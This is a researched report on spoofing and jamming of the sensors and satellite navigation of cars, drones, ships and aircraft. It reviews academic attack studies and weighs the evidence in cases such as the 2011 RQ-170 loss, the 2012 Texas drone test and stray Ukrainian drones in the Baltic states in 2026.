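# Spoofed perception in deployed vehicles and drones, and its lessons for AI security

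## How vehicles and drones sense the world and what spoofing means

Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false input that the system behind it accepts as genuine. Cars with driver assistance, robotaxis and drones act on sensor data, so a person who can falsify that data can influence where the machine goes without touching it. People have done this with false satellite signals, false laser returns, projected images and altered road markings. Some of them meant harm, and others were researchers or pranksters.

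The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) called the manipulation of sensor data "an emerging area of cybersecurity" in its voluntary guidance to manufacturers, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022). It asked them to consider false GPS signals, modified road signs, jammed or spoofed lidar and radar, blinded cameras, and false detections by machine-learning software, as well as the more familiar risk that someone alters a vehicle's software.

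### From sensor to steering wheel

A camera records a detailed flat image but doesn't measure distance directly, and it performs poorly in low light. Lidar times the reflections of infrared laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure an object's distance, direction, and speed toward or away from the sensor. It copes with fog and rain but resolves much less detail than a camera or lidar. A satellite receiver computes its position, its speed, and the time from signals that navigation satellites broadcast. These satellite systems, which include the American GPS and the European Galileo, are called global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Inertial sensors measure acceleration and changes of orientation, so a vehicle can estimate its movement from the last known position when satellite signals fail.

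Suppose a van has stopped in the lane ahead of an automated car. The van appears in the camera image as a patch of pixels and in the lidar data as a cluster of points from its rear doors. In the perception software, one detector draws a box around the pixels, labels it a vehicle and assigns a confidence score, while another fits a three-dimensional box around the points. Localisation combines satellite and inertial readings, usually with a map, to estimate the car's own position, often to within centimetres. The software needs the results of both perception and localisation to determine that the van is in the car's lane. Prediction estimates what the van will do. Planning then picks a path, either braking behind the van or pulling out around it, and control converts the path into commands to the brakes and steering. The car slows, the next image shows the van slightly larger, and the cycle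 repeats.

The planner gets information about the van only through the earlier stages. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), call this a trust assumption, meaning that each module relies on the correctness of the output before it. A false object in perception therefore leads to a wrong plan and then a wrong movement, even if the planning and control software works as its engineers intended.

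Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in a systematization of knowledge (*SoK*) paper on cars, drones and automated guided vehicles, express the same dependence in symbols. They write the sensor data at time *t* as *z*ₜ, the system's state estimate as *x*ₜ and the control output as *u*ₜ. Because *u*ₜ depends on *x*ₜ and *x*ₜ depends on *z*ₜ, an attacker who can change only *z*ₜ can still affect *u*ₜ. They also split the estimate into two parts, one for the vehicle itself, such as its position and velocity, and one for its surroundings, such as obstacles, lanes and pedestrians. Satellite spoofing corrupts the first part, while most tricks with lidar, cameras and road markings corrupt the second.

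Some systems merge the stages. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the AI components of automated cars, reported that end-to-end designs, in which one neural network goes from sensor data to driving decisions, existed only for demonstration. Industry preferred separate modules because engineers could debug them and write safety rules into them. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, October 2026) lists both modular architectures and ones that replace some or all of the pipeline with learned mappings. Systems with merged stages still depend on sensor data, but merging probably makes it harder to find where an error entered.

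Drones run the same loop on a different mix of inputs. Many rely heavily on satellite and inertial readings, or on the apparent motion of the ground in a camera image, and have a simpler picture of their surroundings than a car does. A false position is therefore more serious for them.

Most automated cars combine data from several sensors into one estimate of their surroundings, a process called sensor fusion. In early fusion, the software merges raw or lightly processed data before it looks for objects, for instance by projecting lidar points onto the camera image. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software then matches the results, for instance by treating a lidar box and a camera box as the same van if they overlap enough. Fusion is meant to compensate for each sensor's weaknesses. It also makes an attack harder for someone who can interfere with only one sensor,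 although researchers have attacked the fusion step itself.

### Spoofing, jamming, break-ins and honest mistakes

Jamming overwhelms a signal with noise so that the receiver gets no usable reading. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide for pilots, excerpted in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), distinguishes jamming from spoofing by whether the emission mimics satellite signals. Jamming stops the receiver from acquiring and tracking satellite signals without mimicking them. Spoofing uses signals that resemble the real ones closely enough for a receiver to track, and it can produce a false position, date or time. A jammed receiver can usually detect that it has lost its signal, while a spoofed one may keep reporting a position with no sign of a fault. Xu and colleagues left jamming out of their survey because it is easier to detect and gives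 the attacker less control over what the vehicle does next.

Jamming and spoofing can be hard to tell apart in practice. Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a page from an aircraft equipment manual, warns that a spoofer who only partly captures a receiver will produce effects much like jamming. Sources also define "jamming" differently. A US government guide to GPS equipment, *Improving the Operation and Development of Global Positioning System (GPS) Equipment* (2023), reserves the term for deliberate emissions and calls accidental ones "interference". The Aviation Cyber Initiative's *Best Practices for Airport GPS Disruption Resiliency* uses "jamming" for both, and for solar flares as well. A report that an airport or a ship suffered jamming therefore does not establish that anyone attacked it.

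Spoofing a vehicle's sensors is different from breaking into its computers. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot reach the vehicle's settings or install software on it, and can only change the environment or interfere with the sensor data. Bulusu (2025) contrasts the two kinds of attack in *SoK*, a survey of faults in machines that join computing to physical processes. False GPS signals mislead a navigation system without modifying its software, while an attacker who injects messages into a car's internal network can send steering or braking commands directly. Encryption, access control and code signing protect against such intruders but not against a false object on the road, because the camera is working properly and the manufacturer's own software is processing the image.

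Sensors and software also make mistakes with no adversary present. Bulusu separates three things that everyday speech runs together:

- A *fault* is a deviation in a signal, whether from wear, weather or an attacker.
- An *error* is the deviation that results in the system's estimate of its state.
- A *failure* occurs when errors spread far enough to break a requirement of safety or of the mission.

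Spoofing is a fault that somebody causes on purpose. It does not always make the system fail, and most failures can be explained without it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States, reports in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that partial automation has "considerable limitations in detecting hazards" and that road tests of automated driving systems have exposed similar limitations. A car that brakes when nothing is there, or fails to brake for an obstacle, is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Establishing that an attack occurred requires knowing what the sensor received and who was responsible for it.

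### False objects, missing objects and the person in the seat

Researchers sort attacks on perception mainly by their result. An appearing attack makes a system detect something that is not there, such as an obstacle on an empty road. A hiding attack makes it miss something that is there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applies both categories to road signs, where an appearing attack can cause unexpected emergency braking and a hiding attack can cause a vehicle to miss a stop sign. Khan and colleagues add some intermediate cases, in which the system mistakes one sign for another or loses track of an object's location. False satellite signals fit neither category because they change the vehicle's estimate of its own position rather than what it detects around it.

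The consequences of a false or missing object depend on who is responsible for driving. Driver assistance steers or brakes while a human driver remains responsible. The industry's scale of automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout. According to an April 2026 NTSB page, the features on current consumer vehicles support an attentive driver but do not replace one. A robotaxi is a taxi that an automated system drives, with or without a safety officer on board. It is typically Level 4, which requires no driver as long as the vehicle stays within the conditions its developer has set.

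In a car with driver assistance, a person who can see the real road has a chance to override a spoofed system. But the NTSB found that drivers can disengage from driving for extended periods, and that safety drivers in test vehicles also grow complacent. An empty robotaxi has no driver to step in, so its software has to detect the problem and supply a fallback, meaning whatever the system does once it stops relying on an input. Most drones in autonomous flight are in a similar position, with at best a remote operator.

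### Five grades of evidence

Claims about spoofing rest on different kinds of evidence. The press can describe a missile-range trial, a video of a teenager in front of a robotaxi and a result on recorded driving data all as "self-driving cars fooled". It helps to sort such claims by where the deception took place and who carried it out.

| Grade | What belongs here | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
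| Hostile use in the field | Someone deceives a vehicle, vessel, aircraft or drone in real operation, with hostile intent | Few outsiders get the receiver's records, and the parties may have reasons to boast or deny |
| Harm to bystanders from hostile use | A false signal disturbs people or craft that the attacker was not aiming at | Jamming, spoofing and equipment faults are hard to tell apart afterwards |
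| Pranks on working vehicles | Members of the public trick a vehicle in service for amusement or attention | Usually a single video, with no count of the attempts that failed |
| Demonstrations on commercial products | Researchers test a product that customers can buy or ride in | The setting is artificial, and the software is closed, so researchers must infer the cause |
| Demonstrations on research software or in simulation | Researchers test openly available models, recorded data or a simulated vehicle | The result may not carry over to any product |

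Bystanders have a separate row because a radio signal also reaches receivers other than its target. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more resilient navigation, believes GNSS interference currently affects aircraft more than any other platform, because these signals travel in straight lines and a receiver at altitude is in view of more transmitters.

The grades are not a simple ranking. Hostile use proves that an attack happens outside the laboratory, but it seldom yields a success rate. A simulation can yield a precise success rate without showing whether anybody has ever tried the attack. Pranks fall somewhere between the two. Nobody controls the conditions, but the vehicle is running its real software on a real street.

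Most of the academic literature belongs to the last row of the table. Khan and colleagues searched security, computer-vision, robotics and networking venues, followed citations backwards and forwards, and found 124 candidate papers. They kept the 48 that dated from 2019 to 2025 and dealt with attacks on the perception of road vehicles. The survey excluded drones and accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so it could include a hostile incident or a prank only if such a paper had studied it. In 41 of the 48 studies, the attack manipulates the raw input to the sensors, which is the kind of attack this report covers.

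By the survey's count, only 15 of the 48 papers include real-world testing, and fewer still test in varied weather and light. The survey's table lists real-world conditions for more than 15 studies, so the number seems to depend on how strictly one defines a real-world test. Even the lower figure overstates how many papers tested products, because a physical test may involve only a real camera or lidar connected to a research model. The remaining papers rely on simulators and a small set of recorded driving data, which do not reproduce heavy rain or fog well.

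The reasons for this are practical. Khan and colleagues note that real-world tests need closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive instrumented cars, and that existing simulators are built for developing driving functions and have little support for physical attacks. Testing in general is also split between real-world work and simulation. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners, found that 52.73% of those in industry focused on real-world testing, while 62.30% of academic researchers used simulation, probably because of cost and safety. Only 27% of all participants tested sensors.

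Many published attacks also assume more knowledge than a real attacker would normally have. Khan and colleagues found that most attacks on lidar and radar assume a "white box", in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. Attacks that work without this knowledge mostly target cameras. Manufacturers do not publish their models, so anyone attacking a product normally has to use a transfer attack, which is designed on one model and tried on another whose workings are unknown.

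Laboratory results can overstate the danger of an attack, because an error in one component may not change how a car drives. Shen and colleagues note that a missed object may still be too far away to matter for emergency braking, or the tracking software may make up for a brief miss. When they tested a well-known type of attack on stop-sign detection in a simulated car, under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the results for the detector and for the whole vehicle differed widely and often contradicted each other. Laboratory results can also understate the danger, because small errors can grow. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work in which slight perception errors led to disproportionately large control failures once the vehicle's own movement fed back into what it sensed.

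Simulated tests can mislead engineers in two ways, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from real ones. A simulator whose conditions are easier than real ones creates false confidence by hiding failures that real vehicles would suffer. A simulator with unrealistic artefacts creates false alarms, and engineers then spend time on defects the vehicle does not have. An attack that succeeds only in simulation might be one of these false alarms, and an attack that fails in simulation might still work on a real vehicle.

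The best measurement of how attack success differs between research models and commercial systems comes from Wang and colleagues, who tried published attacks for hiding traffic signs on four commercial car models. The original papers had reported an average transfer success rate of 51.6%, but on the commercial systems 28 of 30 test combinations had no effect, a success rate of 6.67%. However, one attack worked every time against one function of one system, although the paper that introduced it had reported a transfer rate below 20%.

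## False satellite signals that misdirected drones

Most civilian drones and many military ones navigate by satellite, so a false satellite signal can send a drone somewhere its operator never intended. Iran said in 2011 that it had captured an American drone this way. University engineers took over a drone in a controlled test in 2012, and by 2026 Baltic governments were blaming Russian interference for Ukrainian drones that crashed on their territory. Only the university test comes with a technical account from the people who carried it out.

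### How a receiver computes its position

Each navigation satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its position in orbit. A receiver subtracts the time the signal was sent from the time it arrived, then multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A signal that takes 70 milliseconds to arrive has travelled about 21,000 kilometres.

The receiver's own clock is much cheaper than the satellites' clocks, and its error goes into every measurement:

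measured range = true distance + speed of light × clock error

Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the receiver's clock is one microsecond fast, every satellite appears about 300 metres farther away than it is. The receiver has to solve for this clock error as well as its three position coordinates, so it needs at least four satellites. Receivers can use any additional satellites to check whether the measured distances agree and to discard one that does not.

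A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using only the signal's travel time. If a signal arrives a microsecond late, for whatever reason, the calculated distance increases by 300 metres. If an attacker sends false signals whose timings are consistent with one another, the receiver's equations still have a valid solution, but at the wrong position.

The basic civilian GPS signal contains nothing that proves who sent it. The American officers and engineers who designed GPS in 1973 planned a military signal, which the United States later encrypted, and an open one for everybody else. To encourage civilian use, the government published detailed specifications of the open signal. Manufacturers need them to build receivers, but a forger can use them too. Todd Humphreys, who directed the radionavigation laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, told a U.S. House of Representatives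 subcommittee in July 2012 that civilian GPS signals were like Monopoly money, with a detailed structure and no protection against forgery. The real signals are also so weak when they reach the ground that a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them.

The military signal is encrypted, so a forger without the secret key can't produce a convincing copy. Much of the argument over Iran's claim depends on which of the two signals the American drone was using.

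### Iran and the RQ-170

On 29 November 2011, American operators lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone on a CIA mission. Iran announced on 4 December that it had the aircraft, and showed it largely intact on television four days later.

A week later, *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* in The Christian Science Monitor gave the most detailed version of Iran's claim. According to an engineer who said he was working on the captured drone, Iranian specialists jammed its communications link, which left it on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS coordinates, so that it landed in Iran at what it had computed to be its home base in Afghanistan. He attributed damage to the drone's underside to a rough landing, caused by a difference of a few metres in altitude between the real landing site and the home base.

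All of this comes from one unnamed source, though Iran had claimed the capability before the drone went missing. In September 2011 a general in the Revolutionary Guard told the Iranian news agency Fars that Iran had a project "one step ahead of jamming", which could send a GPS-guided missile to a destination of its choosing.

American officials said the drone had malfunctioned. "The Iranians had nothing to do with it," one told the Associated Press (AP) anonymously. A Pentagon spokesman, John Kirby, ruled out "hostile activity of any kind", as ABC's Good Morning America reported. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reported that officials suspected the navigation system and said there was no evidence of hacking, but added that it was not clear how they would know. The CIA then reviewed the incident. According to Iran Times, which relayed a Fox News report, investigators thought that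 one of the drone's three main data streams had begun sending wrong information to its operator, who might have landed it in Iran by mistake. A congressional official called this a purely American technical problem, although the investigators could not reproduce the fault.

Outside experts mostly doubted Iran's claim that it had hacked the GPS of an RQ-170 drone. Ted Beneigh, a specialist in unmanned aircraft at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told AP that interference with the drone's GPS was "highly unlikely", because the drone would have used military signals whose codes are classified. John Pike of the research group GlobalSecurity.org said that anyone able to break such encryption would be robbing banks instead, according to UAS Vision's *Experts Sceptical About Iran’s GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170*, a reprint of a Wired article.

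Richard Langley, a GPS expert at the University of New Brunswick, said in the same article that Iran might not have needed to break the military encryption. If the military signals became unavailable, and if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on the civilian signal, Iran could have forged the civilian one. Both are large assumptions, and the second concerns the design of a secret aircraft. Humphreys also disputed the engineer's explanation for the damage, a rough landing. He called it "nonsense", because anyone who could spoof the receiver as precisely as the engineer claimed would also have controlled the drone's altitude. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" but granted that the incident had left open questions about GPS on drones.

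The timing is also inconclusive. Iran Times inferred from the gap between 29 November and 4 December that nobody in Iran had found the drone for up to five days, which would be odd if Iranian specialists had just guided it to a landing site. Iran's foreign minister said Tehran had held back the news to see how Washington would react. Each government had an obvious reason to prefer its own account. The American account relies on a fault that nobody could recreate, while Iran's relies on a fallback that nobody outside the programme has confirmed. Spoofing remains possible, but the public evidence for it is weak.

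### The University of Texas test

In *Drone Hack*, Shepard and colleagues used the RQ-170 affair to introduce the narrower, testable question of how difficult it would be to spoof a drone that navigates by *civilian* GPS. Humphreys's laboratory had proposed an experiment to the US Department of Homeland Security in February 2012. The department agreed on condition that the university supply the staff and equipment, including the drone.

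The researchers used an unmodified Hornet Mini, an $80,000 unmanned helicopter about a metre and a half long, of a type that police forces used. Its navigation software combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors, a setup that Humphreys told Congress was representative of much larger commercial drones. After a rehearsal in the university's football stadium, the team ran the test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012.

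The drone's operator ordered it to hover about 15 to 18 metres above the desert (the researchers' two accounts differ slightly). The researchers broadcast false GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away, overpowering the real ones, and the drone's receiver began to follow them. The false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot compensated and the drone dropped towards the ground. A safety pilot took manual control about three metres above the ground and prevented a crash.

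Two features that might have been expected to protect the drone failed to do so. Its receiver ran a standard check for satellite ranges that disagree with the rest, but the false ranges all agreed, so the check discarded none of them. The drone also measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported. However, its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict where the drone would be next, so the false speed distorted the height estimate even though the altimeter was working.

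Shepard and colleagues concluded that a fairly sophisticated civilian drone could be hijacked, but they claimed only "short-term" control in three dimensions. Once the receiver follows the false signals, the autopilot no longer corrects for the drone's real movements, so the attacker has to. To do this, the attacker must continuously know the drone's true position to within metres and have a good model of how its autopilot will react. They wrote that making a drone crash was not difficult, "but fine-grained control certainly is". This makes Iran's story somewhat less plausible, because it requires an accurate landing by a larger aircraft whose design the Iranians did not have.

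The conditions also favoured the researchers, because they owned the drone, knew where it was, and tested it while it hovered. The University of Texas at Austin's news release, *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012), describes repeated takeovers, but the published accounts don't give a success rate over a stated number of attempts. The team planned to spoof a moving drone from ten kilometres away the following year.

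Humphreys told Congress that more than 100 university researchers worldwide had the skill to develop a similar spoofing system within a year. He thought rival states could easily do so, but that it was probably beyond terrorist groups without advanced training.

### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

By May 2026 Ukraine was launching drones at oil refineries around St Petersburg almost every day, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). St Petersburg is close to Estonia, and some of the drones ended up in NATO countries. Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński (2026) described three crashes in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, written for the Centre for Eastern Studies, a Polish research institute. One drone crashed near a lake in southern Lithuania on 23 March. Two days later, another crashed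 in the Latvian municipality of Krāslava, and a third hit the chimney of a power station at Auvere in Estonia without interrupting the electricity supply. The institute thought Russian electronic warfare had "likely" sent them off course.

Most official statements about these incidents use the term *electronic warfare*, which covers both jamming and spoofing. A drone that loses its satellite signals to jamming can drift a long way on its remaining sensors without anyone feeding it a false position. A Ukrainian drone in Latvia is therefore fair evidence of interference but, by itself, weak evidence of spoofing.

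The most damaging incident came on 7 May. Radar showed several drones entering eastern Latvia from Russia, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026). Two crashed and a third flew back out. At an oil depot in the town of Rēzekne, firefighters found four damaged storage tanks, all empty, and quickly put out a fire.

In its statement, dated the next day, the ministry said the armed forces could not confirm the drones' origin until they finished investigating. It still held Russia responsible, because Russia was waging the war and its electronic warfare "can alter" the paths of Ukrainian drones. SOFX's *Latvia Ousts Defense Chief After Russia-Diverted Ukrainian Drones Strike Oil Depot* (2026) reported that on 10 May Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed the drones were Ukrainian and said Russia had "deliberately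 diverted" them. Latvia dismissed its defence minister the same day over gaps in drone detection and public warnings.

It is well established that the drones were Ukrainian, since Ukraine had no interest in admitting to an accident on allied soil that it had not caused. Both governments also blame Russian interference, but their public statements include no data from the drones' receivers. The evidence for spoofing in particular is weaker still. Wilson Center's *The Drone Revolution*, an account of a research visit to Latvia, says that a fake signal "presumably generated by Russian forces" sent the drones off course.

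Interference may also explain only part of what happened. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, noted that both drones had hit the same point. In European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026), he suggested that they carried software that searches for targets by their appearance, and that the depot's tanks looked like targets in Russia. If so, interference brought the drones into Latvia, and their own image recognition then identified the depot as a target. Latvia had not confirmed this. The ministry's first statement also fits poorly with his account, because on 8 May searchers had found debris from one drone at the depot and were still looking for where the second had crashed.

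**Estonia and Vilnius.** On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that officials believed the drone was Ukrainian and that no allied jet had shot down such a drone before. The next day a drone alert sent people in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, into shelters, and the authorities closed the airport and cleared parliament. It was the city's first such alert since 2022.

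Livingstone attributes both events to Russian interference. That attribution is based on a general pattern of Ukrainian drones turning up off course when interference was strong, not on any analysis of these two drones. The link to spoofing is weaker here than at Rēzekne, where Ukraine confirmed whose drones they were and said what it thought had gone wrong.

The strongest evidence that Russia was spoofing satellite signals in the region, and not only jamming them, is a statement by Lithuania's communications regulator. Its deputy head, Darius Kuliesius, said in Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (26 May 2026) that Russia had 36 spoofing antennae in Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. He said the false signals now reached up to 450 kilometres, enough to cover the three Baltic states and most of Poland,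 but did not say how the regulator had measured this. He added that interference with mobile networks near the border rose sharply during Ukrainian drone attacks, and that the online bus timetables in the port of Klaipėda, which depend on GPS, stopped working at those times.

Spoofed satellite signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a distant transmitter from anything flying low. By the usual formula for the radio horizon, a transmitter at ground level can reach an aircraft 450 kilometres away only if the aircraft is at least about 12 kilometres up, which is roughly where airliners cruise. For a drone at one kilometre, the limit is about 130 kilometres. Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometres from the nearest point of Kaliningrad, so unless the drones that hit the depot were flying very high, a transmitter closer to their route seems a likelier cause than the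 36 antennae that Lithuania counted. The count shows that Russia could spoof on a large scale, but it does not explain every stray drone.

Officials disagree with analysts about whether Russia meant the drones to land in NATO countries. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said in May that Russia was "deliberately" redirecting them, according to Newswav's *How Ukraine and Russia's drone war spread into Europe*. In the same article, Christina Hayward of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said the diversion might be accidental or deliberate.

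The known facts fit an accident reasonably well. Interference rises during Ukrainian attacks, as one would expect if Russia is defending its refineries, and a drone that misses a target near St Petersburg can easily end up in Estonia or Latvia. The Texas researchers' experience suggests that steering many drones to chosen places would be difficult, because it requires tracking each one closely. Pushing them roughly westward would be easier, and the public evidence doesn't rule it out. Either way, Russia would have known by the end of March where some of the drones were coming down.

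Russia denies interfering with satellite signals and calls the accusations a Western smear. On 7 May its defence ministry accused Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to attack civilian sites in St Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). Later that month its foreign intelligence service said that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from inside the Baltic countries. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, rejected the airspace claim and said that Moscow was looking for excuses for its own vulnerability to attack. Latvia's radar record, if accurate, shows the drones arriving from Russia, which also counts against the Russian account of 7 May.

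On 20 August, Latvia's Ministry of Defence reported in *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026) that a drone shot down over Latvia six days earlier was Ukrainian and had come in from Belarus "most likely" because of Russian electronic warfare. In late November, Russian media reported that drones might have struck Kaliningrad and that objects had flown there from Lithuania. Lithuania's military replied that the only confirmed fact was that air-raid sirens had sounded, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania’s military says Russia uses information attacks to intimidate residents* (2026).

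Attribution may become harder still. In August, Lithuania warned of a possible Russian plan to launch Ukrainian drones at targets in the Baltic states and blame Kyiv, according to Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026). If the warning is right, identifying a wreck as Ukrainian would no longer be enough to show who launched the drone, let alone why it went off course.

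### Lima

Ukraine also uses false satellite signals. Its Lima system, made by Cascade Systems, jams and spoofs satellite navigation to protect against Russian drones and missiles. It can make receivers show their location as Lima, Peru.

Reporters from The New York Times saw this in November 2026. They were following a car towards some of the system's antennas near Kyiv when its driver pulled over. The car's navigation had placed it in Lima, more than 12,000 kilometres away. The RNT Foundation's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026), which reproduces the opening of their article, adds that Ukrainian forces do not run the interference around the clock, despite the constant threat of attack, because satellite navigation is so important to daily life.

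A false position in Peru denies a drone any usable position but is useless for steering it gently towards a chosen place, so the result is closer to jamming than to what the Texas team did. A driver in Kyiv can easily see that the position is wrong, unlike the plausible false positions that people usually worry about with spoofing. Software could also detect the error by rejecting a jump of thousands of kilometres in a few seconds. The navigation system in that car evidently had no working check of this kind.

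The effect on weapons is much less certain. The foundation writes that Lima is "apparently" countering many of Russia's best weapons, including the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile. The Oreshnik's inclusion is surprising because ballistic missiles have traditionally relied on inertial guidance. The foundation itself warns that reporters sometimes misunderstand satellite navigation and that governments at war sometimes spread misinformation. The company that makes Lima and the government that uses it both benefit if people believe it works, and Russia has good reason not to publish its misses. There is better evidence for the effect on the car near Kyiv than for any effect on missiles, but it is a single case.

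### Drones that navigate without satellites

In 2012 Humphreys told Congress that he knew of no commercially available GPS receiver with a dedicated defence against spoofing. He and his colleagues recommended that the United States require spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational drones heavier than 18 pounds (about eight kilograms). They wanted drones that could detect false signals and had a fallback for flying without GPS, though they did not expect any defence to be foolproof.

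Inertial sensors are the obvious fallback, since they receive no outside signal that anyone could forge. Their weakness is drift. The software adds up measured acceleration to get speed, and adds up speed to get distance, so a small constant error in acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of the time:

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, would put a drone's estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors drift more slowly but cost more, and a long-range drone may fly for hours. Designers therefore normally use GPS to correct the inertial readings, and without it a cheap drone drifts off course faster than an expensive one.

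A camera can do part of this correction. The software can estimate speed by tracking how the ground moves through the image, or compute position by matching the image against stored pictures of the route. The second method removes drift while there is something recognisable below, but cloud, darkness, snow and open water make it harder. GPS is central to drone navigation because it works in all weather and does not drift, as Humphreys's group explained in Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*.

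Ukraine says it has made this change in its strike drones. Its defence ministry says AI now lets "middle strike" drones navigate without reliable GPS, avoid disruption from electronic warfare and identify targets at the end of the flight, Euromaidan Press reported in June (*How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026). These claims deserve the same caution as those for Lima, because they come from a wartime government describing its own weapons. They also describe what the drones can do without measuring how often they do it.

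The stray drones are the closest thing to outside evidence, but they are hard to interpret. The drone shot down over Latvia in August had gone off course two months after the ministry's announcement, but Latvia deliberately withheld the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it carried the new navigation. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the drones that flew the same routes and stayed on course. Cameras and better inertial sensors have probably helped, since Ukraine kept up its long-range attacks through heavy interference, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

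Russia appears to have been slower to end its weapons' reliance on satellite navigation. The RNT Foundation infers from the reports about Lima that at least some advanced Russian weapons still depend on satellite signals, even though Russia runs Chayka, a ground-based navigation system whose much stronger signals are exceptionally hard to jam or spoof. The foundation says it has good information that both armies use Chayka for some purposes. It also campaigns for backups of this kind, so a second source would be useful.

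Drones that depend less on satellites bring a different risk. If Kairišs is right about Rēzekne, the drones there had lost their way but could still find something that looked like a target.

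## Ships, aircraft and cars under false satellite signals

A transmitter that misleads drones can also mislead any other satellite receiver within range. Most of the ships, aircraft and cars that computed false positions in 2026 were probably not the intended targets. The harm depended largely on what the crew or the software could check the position against, such as a radar picture of the coast, a radio beacon or a detailed street map.

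### Ships in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within a day, ships in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman were broadcasting impossible positions over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system that sends each ship's identity and computed position to other ships and to the shore. *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf*, published by Windward, which sells ship-tracking analysis, described vessels that appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on land in Iran. One very large oil tanker waiting off Qatar appeared in six different areas within 24 hours.

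A jammed receiver normally has no position to broadcast, so a ship whose broadcast position is on a runway has probably accepted a false signal, although Windward calls all of this jamming. In *Electronic Fog of War*, Schuler (2026) reported another pattern that looks like spoofing. The tracking platform MarineTraffic showed ships off the United Arab Emirates (UAE) sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, on tracks they were not following.

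AIS sends the false positions to other ships, whose chart displays plot them. Todd Humphreys, who ran the 2012 drone test, called the result "just chaos on your electronic chart display" in the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). A crew whose own receiver is working can therefore still see nearby ships plotted in the wrong places.

Estimates of the number of affected ships vary widely. Lloyd's List counted cargo-carrying ships in *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* and extended the count to 7 March in *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise*. Dawn's *Ships on land and cars in the sea* (2026) carried an estimate from the tracking company Kpler. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which advises merchant crews, combined open-source monitoring with shipping industry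 reports.

| Source | Period | Affected ships |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's List | 28 February to 2 March | 655 different cargo ships |
| Lloyd's List | 7 March | 559 cargo ships |
| Windward | 24 hours at the start of the war | More than 1,100 vessels |
| Windward | 7 March | More than 1,650 vessels |
| Kpler, in Dawn | 28 February to about 12 March | Up to 1,000, or half the ships present |
| JMIC | 24 hours to 10 March | Several hundred |

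Much of the difference probably comes from which vessels each source counts. Windward mentions tugs and offshore vessels, which Lloyd's List leaves out. Windward puts the number of vessels in the area at roughly 10,000, while Kpler's estimate implies about 2,000.

The totals over several days are less reliable. Lloyd's List also reported that interference had affected 2,694 vessels in the first eight days, an average of 337 a day. Its daily figures for that period range from about 280 to 560, so the total looks like a sum of daily counts, with many ships counted more than once. The "thousands of vessels" in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* may have the same problem. Windward first gave 1,100 as the figure for 24 hours, but a later summary gives it for the first two weeks.

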